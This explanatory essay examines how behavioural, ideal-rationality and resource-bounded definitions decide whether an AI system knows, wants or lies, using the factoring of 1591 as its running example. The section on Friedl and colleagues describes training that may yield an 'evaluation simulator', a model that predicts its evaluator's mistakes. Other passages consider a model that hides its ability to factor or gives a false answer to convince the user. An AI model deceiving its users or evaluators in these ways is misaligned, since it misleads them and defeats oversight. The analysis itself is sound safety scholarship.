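# Resource-bounded definitions of knowledge, goals and deception in AI systems

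## What is at issue when we say an AI system knows, wants or lies?

People who test AI systems for safety often report that a model knows how to do something dangerous, wants some outcome, or has lied to a user. The formal theories behind these words come from philosophy, economics and computer science, and most of them describe a reasoner with unlimited time to think. AI systems have limited time, memory and data, so one line of research tries to define knowing, wanting and lying by what an agent can compute within such limits.

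A small arithmetical case shows where the limits make a difference. A user gives a language model the number 1591 and asks for its prime factors, the primes that multiply to give it. The model fails to find them and answers that 1591 is prime. The user then asks whether 43 × 37 = 1591, and the model confirms this at once, since the product equals (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. Did the model know the factors before the user supplied them? And was its first answer a mistake or a lie? (Leading models can in fact factor a number this small. It stands in for numbers with hundreds of digits, where the same gap between checking and finding remains.)

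The philosopher Robert Stalnaker posed the puzzle about knowledge for people before there were language models, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Stalnaker asks, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" Most people cannot quickly name the factors, but they can quickly check that 37 × 43 = 1591, and the two answers have the same content. An account of knowledge should cover what people know while nobody is questioning them, but the evidence is their answers, which change with the wording of the question.

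Three kinds of definition give different answers to whether an AI system knows, wants or lies. A behavioural definition refers only to the system's outputs in given situations. An ideal-rationality definition refers to what a reasoner with unlimited computation would believe or do, given the system's information and aims. A resource-bounded definition refers to what the system can compute within a stated limit on time, memory, samples or another resource.

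On a behavioural definition, whether the model knew the factors of 1591 depends on which questions the evaluator counts. The model could recognise the factors but not name them. If knowing them requires naming them, "1591 is prime" is just an error. If recognising them is enough, the statement contradicts something the model accepts, which makes it look like a lie.

Under an ideal-rationality definition, the model knew the factors all along, because an unlimited reasoner would have derived them from the rules of arithmetic, which the model has. The false answer therefore can't be an honest mistake, and it is a lie if the model gave it to convince the user.

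A resource-bounded definition gives no result until someone states the limit. Suppose a model can factor 1591 only by trying one prime after another. The twelfth prime, 37, is the first that divides it exactly. Under the definition, a model with time for twelve divisions knew the factors because it could have found them, while a model with time for only four did not, so its wrong answer was a mistake. A model that has time for twelve divisions but stops after four is an awkward case. It could have found the factors, but it seems harsh to call its wrong answer a lie.

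### Knowledge and possible worlds

The standard formal account of knowledge uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in all the worlds that the agent considers possible, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. The agent learns by ruling out worlds. For example, if a card is drawn face down from an ordinary deck, a player who has seen nothing considers 52 worlds possible, one for each card. If the player then glimpses that the card is red, 26 worlds remain. The player now knows that the card is not a spade, because it is not a spade in any of those worlds, but does not know that it is a heart, because it is a heart in only half of them.

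The account works well for cards but badly for arithmetic. Since 43 × 37 equals 1591 in all 52 worlds, and in any other world one might describe, an agent knows this on the account whatever it has seen. The user's mention of 43 and 37 in the example therefore carried no information on this account, because it ruled out no worlds. Theorists use the term logical omniscience for the general assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Pucella point out that the assumption fails in computer security, where an analyst may want to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number.

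Defenders of the possible-worlds account reply that a person who is ignorant of a piece of mathematics doesn't know what a sentence such as "43 × 37 = 1591" expresses, and that what it expresses varies from world to world. Zeynep Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* defends this view and identifies its most pressing problem, which is that it still attributes too much mathematical knowledge if agents know everything that their knowledge entails. Someone who knows what each digit means and how the rules combine them would then also know what the whole sentence expresses. Soysal therefore adds a computational model of knowledge and belief, so even this defence of the standard account relies on what agents can compute.

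### Belief, wanting and expected utility

Knowledge in this sense is all or nothing. For uncertain belief, theorists use credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that follow the rules of probability. Wanting enters through utility, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in it:

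EU(act) = Σ credence(outcome, given the act) × utility(outcome)

On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. An observer can also use the theory to infer what an agent wants from its choices. This inference requires an assumption about what the agent believes, so it depends on the kind of definition used.

Suppose a model cares only about the truth, so a true answer is worth 1 to it and a false answer 0. It has to say whether 1591 is prime. An ideal reasoner has credence 0 that it is, so the expected utility is 0 for "prime" and 1 for "not prime". If an ideal reasoner says "prime" anyway, it cannot care only about the truth, and an observer has to suppose some other aim that the false answer serves.

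Suppose a limited model has ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors and has no time to test others. Between 1500 and 1700 there are 46 numbers with none of these factors, and 27 of them are prime. If the model uses that proportion as its credence, "prime" has an expected utility of about 0.59 and "not prime" about 0.41. A model whose only goal is to give a true answer will therefore output "prime". The output is the same false sentence in both cases, and an observer who treats the limited model as an ideal reasoner will attribute to it an aim it does not have.

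The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the difficulty to standard Bayesianism, the theory of belief as credence, which assumes that the agent can access everything instantly. Schwarz would like a more realistic model to drop this assumption without committing to details of how the agent's mind works, but doubts that this is possible, because how quickly an agent can reach a piece of information may depend on lower-level facts that follow no simple pattern. This is a worry for resource-bounded definitions too. "Twelve divisions" is a clear limit only because the example fixed the method in advance, and a model that factored some other way would need a different limit.

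### Lying

The ordinary idea of a lie combines belief and wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives what it calls the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. No definition is universally accepted, and philosophers have attacked every part of this one, but it is the usual starting point.

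On the traditional definition of lying, a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has still lied, whereas a speaker who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not. The falsity of "1591 is prime" is therefore not enough to show that a model lied when it said so. An evaluator also has to establish what the model believed and what it was trying to bring about.

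Lying is also narrower than deceiving. A model that had found the factors could say that 1591 has no prime factor below 30, to make the user think it is prime. The statement is misleading, but it is not a lie, because it is true and the model believes it.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. The encyclopedia also quotes a version by the philosopher Isenberg, on which it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement. A model might do no arithmetic, have no view about whether 1591 is prime, and say "prime" because a confident answer will satisfy the user. This is a lie on Isenberg's wording, provided the model intends the user to believe the answer, but not on the traditional wording, because the model does not believe that 1591 is not prime. The difference may matter more for machines than for people, because systems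 that produce fluent answers to questions they have not worked out may often be in this position.

### Polynomial time and the difficulty of factoring

A resource-bounded definition needs a way to state its limit. A limit in seconds would tie the definition to a particular computer. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources needed to solve problems, theorists instead measure how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists generally call such algorithms efficient, and those whose steps grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ, inefficient.

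Aaronson gives reasons for drawing the line there. It stays in the same place under almost any reasonable model of a computer, although quantum computers may be an exception. A polynomial-time program that calls another as a subroutine also still runs in polynomial time. Aaronson grants the obvious objection that an algorithm taking n to the power 10,000 steps counts as efficient but would be useless, while one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient but would be much faster in practice. The defence is that, for the problems people have studied, "polynomial" has usually matched "fast enough to use".

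Multiplication can be done in polynomial time. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Factoring appears to take longer than polynomial time on ordinary computers. Trying divisors means searching up to the square root of the number, so every two added digits make the search about ten times longer. The fastest known method, the number field sieve, is much faster. Its running time grows roughly like 2 raised to the cube root of n, ignoring constants and smaller terms, but that still eventually outgrows every polynomial.

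A recent calculation shows how much more computation it can take to find an answer than to check it. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with Anthropic's model Claude and prints the two prime factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. The school method takes 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second. Finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year), according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on those processors.

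Testing whether a number is prime is easier than factoring it. Polynomial-time methods exist for testing, as Aaronson notes, but none is known for factoring on an ordinary computer. A system can therefore establish that a very long number is not prime without being able to find its factors. A polynomial-time limit may well excuse the system for reporting that it cannot name them. The limit is a much weaker excuse for stating that the number is prime, since the system could have checked.

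The claim that a system could not have worked something out is often a claim about the best methods known at the time, and a new algorithm can overturn it. For example, computer scientists believe factoring is hard because decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google Research published AI-generated papers proving the running time of the number field sieve, which had rested on unproved conjectures. That result concerns one factoring method and does not rule out a faster one. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*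 (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that depends on the difficulty of factoring.

### Why the choice matters for safety tests

Any safety test of what a model knows, intends or conceals relies on one of these definitions, whether or not the testers state it. Suppose testers want to find out whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent, and its training data contains enough chemistry to derive a method with sufficient reasoning. On an ideal-rationality definition, the model knows the method, but so would almost any model trained on the same textbooks, so the test could hardly distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. On a behavioural definition, a model that refuses every question in the test does not know the method, even if it would give the method in response to a differently worded request. Testers who use a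 resource-bounded definition have to say how much computation they allow, because a model that doesn't count as knowing the method under a small limit may count as knowing it under a larger one.

The choice also affects what developers do about a bad result. Suppose a model says that 1591 is prime. If it ran out of time before finding the factors, more time to reason should correct the answer. If it found the factors but wanted the user to believe the number was prime, more time will not help and may let it construct a more convincing lie.

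## What do definitions by behaviour and by ideal rationality miss?

People who test AI systems can often see only the outputs, so a definition that refers only to outputs is appealing. Some philosophers also defend this kind of definition, because they hold that claims about belief and desire have always been claims about behaviour.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) starts from three ways people predict what a thing will do. They can work out its physical make-up and apply the laws of physics. They can assume it will work as designed, which is how someone who sets an alarm clock knows when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. For more complicated things, they adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation,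 and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, someone playing chess against a computer predicts that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

On Dennett's account, a system believes something if that belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour, and there is nothing more to believing than that. The account excludes objects such as lecterns. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and believes that standing still will achieve this, predicts nothing that we did not already know.

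Dennett denies that this makes belief a matter of opinion. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but he holds that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street without attributing beliefs to anyone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that many different finger movements and sounds are all ways of ordering the same 500 shares.

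A model might call 1591 prime and then agree that 43 × 37 = 1591. Dennett's intentional stance may not determine what such a model believes. A predictor using the stance starts by assuming that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". Dennett expressly sets aside the problem of how far to revise for an agent with limited powers of inference. He also thinks that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. To determine what the model believes, the predictor would need some idea of which inferences it can make in the time it has.

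### Knowing as what a machine would list

Samuel Alexander, in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a more exact behavioural definition, restricted to sentences of arithmetic and sentences about what the machine knows. A machine knows such a sentence if it would eventually include it in its answer to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." (EA, or Epistemic Arithmetic, is the formal language in question.)

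The definition looks circular, because the word "know" appears in the command. Alexander replies that the machine's response depends on how the machine understands the word, not on how philosophers define it. He gives the example of a man who shows a friend a red card and a blue card and demands the "blurple" one. The man can define "blurple" as the colour she picks, and since she has never heard of his definition, her choice cannot depend on it.

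Alexander's machine is idealised. It understands English, obeys every command, never tires and has unlimited time and memory. With unlimited time, a machine that could factor only by trial division would eventually list the factors of a thousand-digit number as well as those of 1591. So although the definition refers only to behaviour, for such a machine it gives the same results as an ideal-rationality definition. The assumption of obedience is equally unrealistic, since a real model may refuse the command or leave things out of its list.

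A simpler test would be to ask the machine, "Do you know this sentence? (Yes or no)". Alexander calls a sentence "quick-known" if the machine would answer yes, and proves that this gives odd results. The proof runs as follows:

1. The machine is deterministic, so a computer could work out its answer to any such question.
2. No computer can work out, for every sentence, whether it follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. A computer that could do so would also solve the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.
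3. So if the machine never says yes to a falsehood, there must be some provable sentences to which it does not say yes. Take one with the shortest proof.
4. Either that sentence is an axiom, or it follows in a single step from two earlier sentences in its proof. Those two have shorter proofs, so the machine says yes to both.

The machine therefore either fails to quick-know an axiom or claims to know A and "if A then B" without claiming to know B. Alexander concludes that quick-knowing is a poor definition of idealised knowledge.

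The proof also shows how much a behavioural definition can depend on wording. Suppose a truthful machine would list every provable sentence when told to list what it knows. If it also never says yes to a falsehood, there must be sentences that it would list but would not claim to know when asked about them individually. Neither wording is clearly right, and an evaluator cannot tell from the machine's behaviour which to use.

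Ordinary cases raise the same difficulty. Aaronson asks whether a four-year-old knows that addition is commutative, meaning that the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum. She wouldn't understand the question in those words, but if someone asked her whether reshuffling a stack of books could make it taller, she would probably get it right. Whether an evaluator concludes that she has the knowledge therefore depends on which question they count.

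### The giant lookup table

Rewording shows that behaviour can be ambiguous evidence. A thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is meant to show the stronger claim that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in whether they think.

Block considers the view that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He then supposes that the conversation lasts at most an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time, so a large enough team could in principle write down every string in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far, picks one at random and prints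 the next line. It always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every remark in advance.

Block argues that this fits the ordinary idea of intelligence. Suppose someone plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The chess is brilliant, but an onlooker who learns how it's done will stop thinking the player is brilliant.

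One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation allows 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a merely possible counterexample can refute it. Defenders of the behavioural view can instead change the definition to require sensible replies produced without an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this gives up the main point, because the new definition refers to what goes on inside the machine.

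This repair adds a computational limit to a behavioural definition. Aaronson reports that many critics of John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment similarly argued that a program compact enough to run in the real world could hold a conversation only if it represented concepts and had some ability to learn and reason, whereas a giant table would need neither. Aaronson observes that if they are right, the difference between polynomial and exponential resources determines which of two systems with identical behaviour has a mind. He finds the response interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

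Block raises a problem for the repair, and it also affects resource-bounded definitions. If the system only has to delay the combinatorial explosion until the test ends, a smaller table with some clever tricks might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may also work only because the problems people face are short.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the thought experiment, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters and its inner processes do not. It is also unclear how well the argument carries over from intelligence to knowledge. Someone who has memorised that 43 × 37 = 1591 knows it, even without having worked it out, but knowing how to factor is different. A table of factors for every four-digit number would fit in a book, so a tester who asks only about four-digit numbers cannot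 tell a system that uses the table from one that has a method. For 270-digit numbers the table would need about 9 × 10^269 entries, so a system that factors them reliably must be using something other than a table. How well a system performs as the questions get longer is therefore better evidence of a method than any number of right answers to short questions.

### The case for behaviour

The best argument for behavioural definitions is that they work for any system, whatever is inside it. Alexander imagines scientists who study one machine closely and define its knowledge as the contents of its "Memory Bank 35". That definition is useless for a machine that has no such bank. Block agrees that it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because they process information differently from humans. He claims only that some inner processes rule intelligence out.

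Behaviour is also public, so two evaluators who disagree about what a model's internal states mean can still agree about what it printed. For Dennett, the intentional stance is powerful because it leaves out the details of how a system works. An observer can use it to predict what a stockbroker will do without knowing anything about the broker's neurons.

These are good reasons to use behaviour as evidence, but weaker reasons to use it as a definition. A system can have an ability without showing it. Block's example is an intelligent machine that does not act intelligently because it is programmed to believe that doing so is not in its interest. Block therefore states the behavioural view in terms of capacities instead of dispositions. A disposition is what the system would do in a given situation, while a capacity is what it would do in that situation if its internal states were suitable,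 for example if it wanted to answer. A definition by capacity correctly counts the uncooperative machine as intelligent, but only by referring to internal states, which the behavioural definition was supposed to avoid.

### How possible worlds lead to logical omniscience

An ideal-rationality definition avoids the problem of wording, because an ideal reasoner gives consistent answers however the question is put. The cost is logical omniscience, which follows from defining knowledge as truth in all the worlds that the agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella set out the two principles that do the work, which are steps 1 and 2 here:

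1. The agent knows every logical truth. A logical truth is true in all possible worlds, so it is true in all those that the agent considers possible.
2. If the agent knows A and knows "if A then B", it knows B. In each world that the agent considers possible, A and "if A then B" are both true, so B is true there as well.
3. If B follows logically from A, then "if A then B" is a logical truth, and the agent knows it by step 1. So if the agent knows A, it knows B by step 2.

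The derivation takes no account of time or memory, so the agent knows B whether the proof from A to B has two lines or two billion. Blocking this conclusion requires changing the definition, for example by letting the agent consider worlds in which the laws of logic fail, or by defining knowledge in terms of an algorithm that the agent runs.

Switching from knowledge to degrees of belief does not solve this problem. If an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities spread over possible worlds, every logical truth gets a probability of 1, because it is true in all of them. Any definition of honesty that refers to what an agent finds most probable has the same problem if it assumes those probabilities are ideal.

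### Honesty in a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent definition of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021.

Friedl and colleagues describe the system's environment with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the environment, the agent's decision (here, its answer to a question) and its utility, which is the score it receives in training. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe. In their main example, an agent receives weather reports with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine,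 so it is "latent" for the developers, and they cannot directly reward the agent for answering correctly.

There are two models of the environment in this set-up. One is the true causal model. The other is the agent's subjective model, which represents what the agent believes about causes and probabilities and may be wrong. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the subjective model, given what the agent has observed. In symbols, where Pr_A stands for probability in the agent's subjective model, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

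Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, but this time they wrongly report that a player is offside. If he repeats their call, he is honest, but the call is false. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and makes the wrong call. He is also honest, because the call matches his own mistaken model.

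Friedl and colleagues then prove that the gap closes if the agent's observations always settle the true value and the agent is capable enough. Capable enough means that its expected score stays close to the best possible score however the environment shifts. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that such an agent's subjective model must be close to the true one. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so when the errors in the subjective model are small enough, it gives that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess. The honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones. The theorem holds for almost all environments of a restricted type, in which the agent makes one decision that affects only its score.

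### When correct feedback isn't enough

The paper's main result is that developers who reward true answers cannot be certain of training an honest agent. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and the human engineer who evaluates it never makes a mistake during training. An agent that reports its own best guess will then earn the same scores as one that predicts the engineer's opinion. Outside training, both may be given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the bug, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, reports that the code is correct.

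According to the theorem, if the evaluator would go wrong in some situation outside training, and the training method does not favour some agents that perform optimally in training over others, then the method may produce the simulator. The theorem does not establish that this will happen or how likely it is. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest, because matching those mistakes earns a higher score than reporting the truth.

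Behavioural tests also face this problem, because the honest agent and the simulator can give the same answers throughout training. No test confined to those situations will separate them. They behave differently elsewhere, unlike a thinker and Block's table, which could match in every conversation. But they differ only where the evaluator gets the answer wrong, so the evaluator is badly placed to tell which of the two is being honest. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work might use feedback from the system's internal workings.

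### What the definition makes of an honest failure

Friedl and colleagues note in a footnote that more computing power might let one agent do better than another with the same model of the world, but they "will instead assume that all agents make optimal use of their world models."

The assumption matters for a number like 1591. Suppose the agent's subjective model includes arithmetic, so that a number's value determines whether it is prime. Once the agent observes 1591, its subjective model gives "not prime" a probability of 1, and "not prime" is the only honest answer. A limited agent that runs out of time and answers "prime" because that seems more likely counts as dishonest, even though this was the best guess it could reach. If the question is what the smallest prime factor is, every answer except 37 is dishonest.

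Encryption is a more realistic example. To make an RSA key, someone picks two secret primes and publishes their product. In a causal diagram, the primes are latent, the product is observable, and arrows run from the primes to the product. Since only one pair of primes gives that product, anyone who sees it is "in a position to know" the primes, as Friedl and colleagues define the phrase. A system that understands how such keys work but cannot find the primes therefore counts as dishonest whenever it guesses them wrong. Friedl and colleagues write that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is "always attainable, even for real, epistemically limited agents". That is true of agents who lack information, such as the referee, but not of agents who have the information and lack the computation.

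One reply is that the subjective model may be coarser than this, since the definition does not require it to contain all of arithmetic. A limited agent's model might represent only that a number of this size with no very small factors is probably prime, so "prime" would be the honest answer. This gives the right result, but evaluators must then decide which model to attribute to the agent. The same agent can multiply 43 by 37 and get 1591, so it does have the relevant arithmetic. Its model leaves out the consequences of that arithmetic because the agent could not work them out in time. The choice of model therefore depends on a computational limit that the definition does not specify.

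The coarse model also fits poorly with the theorem that honesty and truthfulness coincide, because that theorem is about agents that perform almost optimally. For questions about factors, this means agents that can factor. The result about evaluation simulators is less affected, since two limited agents could also agree throughout training and differ afterwards. Which of them training produces may depend on which requires less computation, but that result assumes that the training method favours neither.

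Friedl and colleagues could also reply that their definition is meant as a goal for developers, not as a description of a real system's mind. Idealisation is normal in this kind of work. Alexander defends his tireless machine by comparing it to the frictionless plane in physics, which helps people understand real slopes even though none is frictionless. As a goal, the definition has clear merits, because it separates honesty from truthfulness, explains why a mistaken referee is not a liar, and shows exactly where training by feedback can go wrong.

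A definition that works as a goal may not work as a test. Suppose evaluators score a model by how often its answers match the most probable value in an ideal version of its world model. A model that can't factor large numbers and a model that can but hides the result will both get low scores on questions about factors, so the scores won't distinguish them.

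## Can knowledge be defined as what an agent can compute?

To distinguish a model that cannot work out the factors of a large number from one that can but hides them, a definition of knowledge has to refer to the method each model uses. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) proposes such a definition. It keeps the possible-worlds account for implicit knowledge, which is whatever follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent can work it out. It adds algorithmic knowledge, which an agent has of a fact when its own algorithm outputs "Yes" to the question of whether the agent knows that fact.

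Defining knowledge as what an agent can compute was meant to give a notion of knowledge that agents could act on. Network engineers often say that one machine should stop resending a message once it "knows" that another has received it. The first machine might be able to infer this before an acknowledgement arrives, from a third machine's message that could only have been sent after the receipt. In practice it doesn't make that inference and keeps resending until it gets the acknowledgement. The engineers are therefore using "knows" to describe what the machine checks, not everything its information implies.

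### The algorithm as part of the agent

At each moment an agent is in a local state, which contains all the information available to it. Halpern and colleagues treat this state as a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the agent's algorithm and ℓ is the rest of its data. To find out whether the agent knows a statement φ, one runs A on φ and ℓ. The algorithm always stops, with one of three outputs:

- "Yes" means that the agent knows φ.
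- "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false.
- "?" means that the algorithm cannot work out whether the agent knows φ.

The formal definition is then a single line, in which Xφ stands for "the agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ":

Xφ is true exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because it isn't enough that some algorithm would give the right answer. For any question about whether the agent knows φ, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" is right, and anybody can run both. But an agent that doesn't know which one to trust has learned nothing, so having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake, because either the prompt "answer yes" or the prompt "answer no" will elicit the correct answer to any yes-or-no question,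 but only the evaluator knows which.

The algorithm holds what the agent knows how to do, and the data holds what it knows about the world. Halpern and colleagues admit that this distinction is not always obvious. A decryption key, for example, could count as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, and they leave the choice to whoever is modeling the agent. The choice is harder for a neural network, whose weights store facts and procedures together.

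The definition contains no time limit. Time in the framework passes in rounds, and the algorithm has to finish within one round, so the limit depends on how long a round is. A longer computation has to be spread over several rounds. Suppose that a round allows four divisions, and that an agent tests whether 1591 is composite (not prime) by dividing it by each prime in turn. The agent outputs "?" in the first round, after ruling out 2, 3, 5 and 7, and "?" again in the second. In the third round it reaches 37 and outputs "Yes". Under this definition, a model that had time for twelve divisions but stopped after four never had algorithmic knowledge that 1591 is composite, although it could have acquired it.

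Someone still has to choose the algorithm and the length of a round. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) make the general point in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that to determine what a machine knows, one has to specify both the information in it and the sort of reasoning it is supposed to do.

### Soundness and completeness

The definition allows an algorithm to answer "Yes" to a falsehood. If a model's algorithm outputs "Yes" when given "1591 is prime", the model has algorithmic knowledge that 1591 is prime, even though 1591 is composite. Halpern and colleagues accept this and say they have really defined "a notion of belief".

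An algorithm gives an agent knowledge rather than just belief if it is sound. A sound algorithm outputs "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement and "No" only when the agent lacks it, so whatever the agent knows by a sound algorithm is true. An algorithm is complete if it never outputs "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide, and the agent is logically omniscient again.

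Soundness is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" never makes a mistake. Halpern and colleagues therefore connect soundness with an agent's rationality and completeness with its expertise, which is greater the less often its algorithm outputs "?". Hector Levesque designed a question-answering method that is only partly complete. For statements in a certain standard form, it runs in polynomial time and never outputs "Yes" wrongly, but it misses some of the consequences of the information it has been given.

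The soundness condition is a problem for anyone who wants to define knowledge without ideal reasoners, because soundness is defined by implicit knowledge, which is what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Soundness is also hard to verify, because it covers every statement and every state the agent could be in, and no finite series of correct answers can establish that.

### Card players and code breakers

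What an agent knows can depend on both its data and its algorithm, as two blackjack players show. A novice's data is the cards in hand and those face up on the table, and the novice's algorithm is a simple rule for deciding whether to draw another card. An expert also remembers cards from earlier rounds and uses a better rule. The odds are against the novice but favour a sufficiently skilled card counter. Even with the same data, the two players could know different things because they use different algorithms.

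Halpern and colleagues also apply the definition to encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring. Suppose two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the secret key, such as the factors of a large number. The encrypted text determines the message's content, so both agents have implicit knowledge of the content. Only the agent with the key can decode it efficiently, so only that agent has algorithmic knowledge. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty would count the agent without the key as dishonest if it guessed the content wrongly. On the algorithmic definition, that agent didn't know the content, so a wrong guess can be an honest mistake.

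The 1591 puzzle shows a gap in this account. The algorithm receives the statement as an input, so an agent that can multiply will output "Yes" when given "43 × 37 = 1591". It therefore has algorithmic knowledge of that equation even if nobody has ever mentioned 43 or 37 to it. But this does not settle whether the agent knows what the factors are, because naming them requires outputting numbers and the algorithm only answers "Yes", "No" or "?".

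### Awareness and impossible worlds

Other approaches avoid logical omniscience without specifying an algorithm. In the awareness approach, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of it. The person building the model lists the statements the agent is aware of. Halpern and Pucella recommend this approach when how the agent computes is unknown or doesn't matter. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know what algorithm Eve uses, so she considers some worlds possible in which Eve is aware of the content and others in which Eve is not. If an agent counts as aware of every statement for which a sound algorithm gives a definite answer, the algorithm determines the list of statements the agent is aware of.

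Another approach lets the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. Someone who hasn't worked out whether 1591 is prime can then consider one world in which it is prime and another in which it is composite, although only the second is possible. Halpern and Pucella think this describes such a person better than awareness does. The awareness approach could use a single world, in which 1591 is composite and the person is unaware of that, but this would leave out the person's uncertainty. However, it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include.

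Moses had already proposed a treatment of resource-bounded knowledge in 1988, and he, Halpern and Mark Tuttle extended it to zero-knowledge proofs. Halpern and colleagues regard that work as a precursor similar in spirit to the 1994 model, although the two differ significantly.

Some logics for "resource-bounded" agents limit the agents' information instead of their reasoning. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) describes perfect reasoners who have to pay for answers. In its example, three countries want to learn a fact about the universe that only an expensive telescope can reveal. None can afford one alone, but two of them can if they share the cost. Such a budget explains why an agent has not observed something, but not why an agent that has been given the number 1591 does not know its factors.

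### Algorithms that are probably right

Many practical algorithms make random choices and are sometimes wrong, so they are not sound. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend the definition to cover them. One of their examples is Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which picks a number at random and uses it in a quick calculation. If the number being tested is prime, the output is always "Yes", so a "No" proves that the number is composite. A "Yes" is not conclusive, because a composite number also produces one with a probability of at most one half.

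Halpern and Pucella treat the "Yes" as evidence. They measure the weight that an output gives to a hypothesis as follows:

weight = Pr(output, if the hypothesis is true) / sum of Pr(output, if h is true) over every hypothesis h

A single "Yes" from Rabin's test gives the hypothesis "prime" a weight of at least 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. Repeating the test quickly strengthens the evidence, since a composite number has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent runs.

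The weight does not depend on how likely the hypothesis was beforehand, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose Bob tosses a coin ten times to find out whether it is fair or has two heads, and he gets ten heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/1024, so the weight for "two heads" is 1024/1025, or more than 0.999. But if only one coin in a million has two heads, the probability that Bob's coin does is still about 0.1%.

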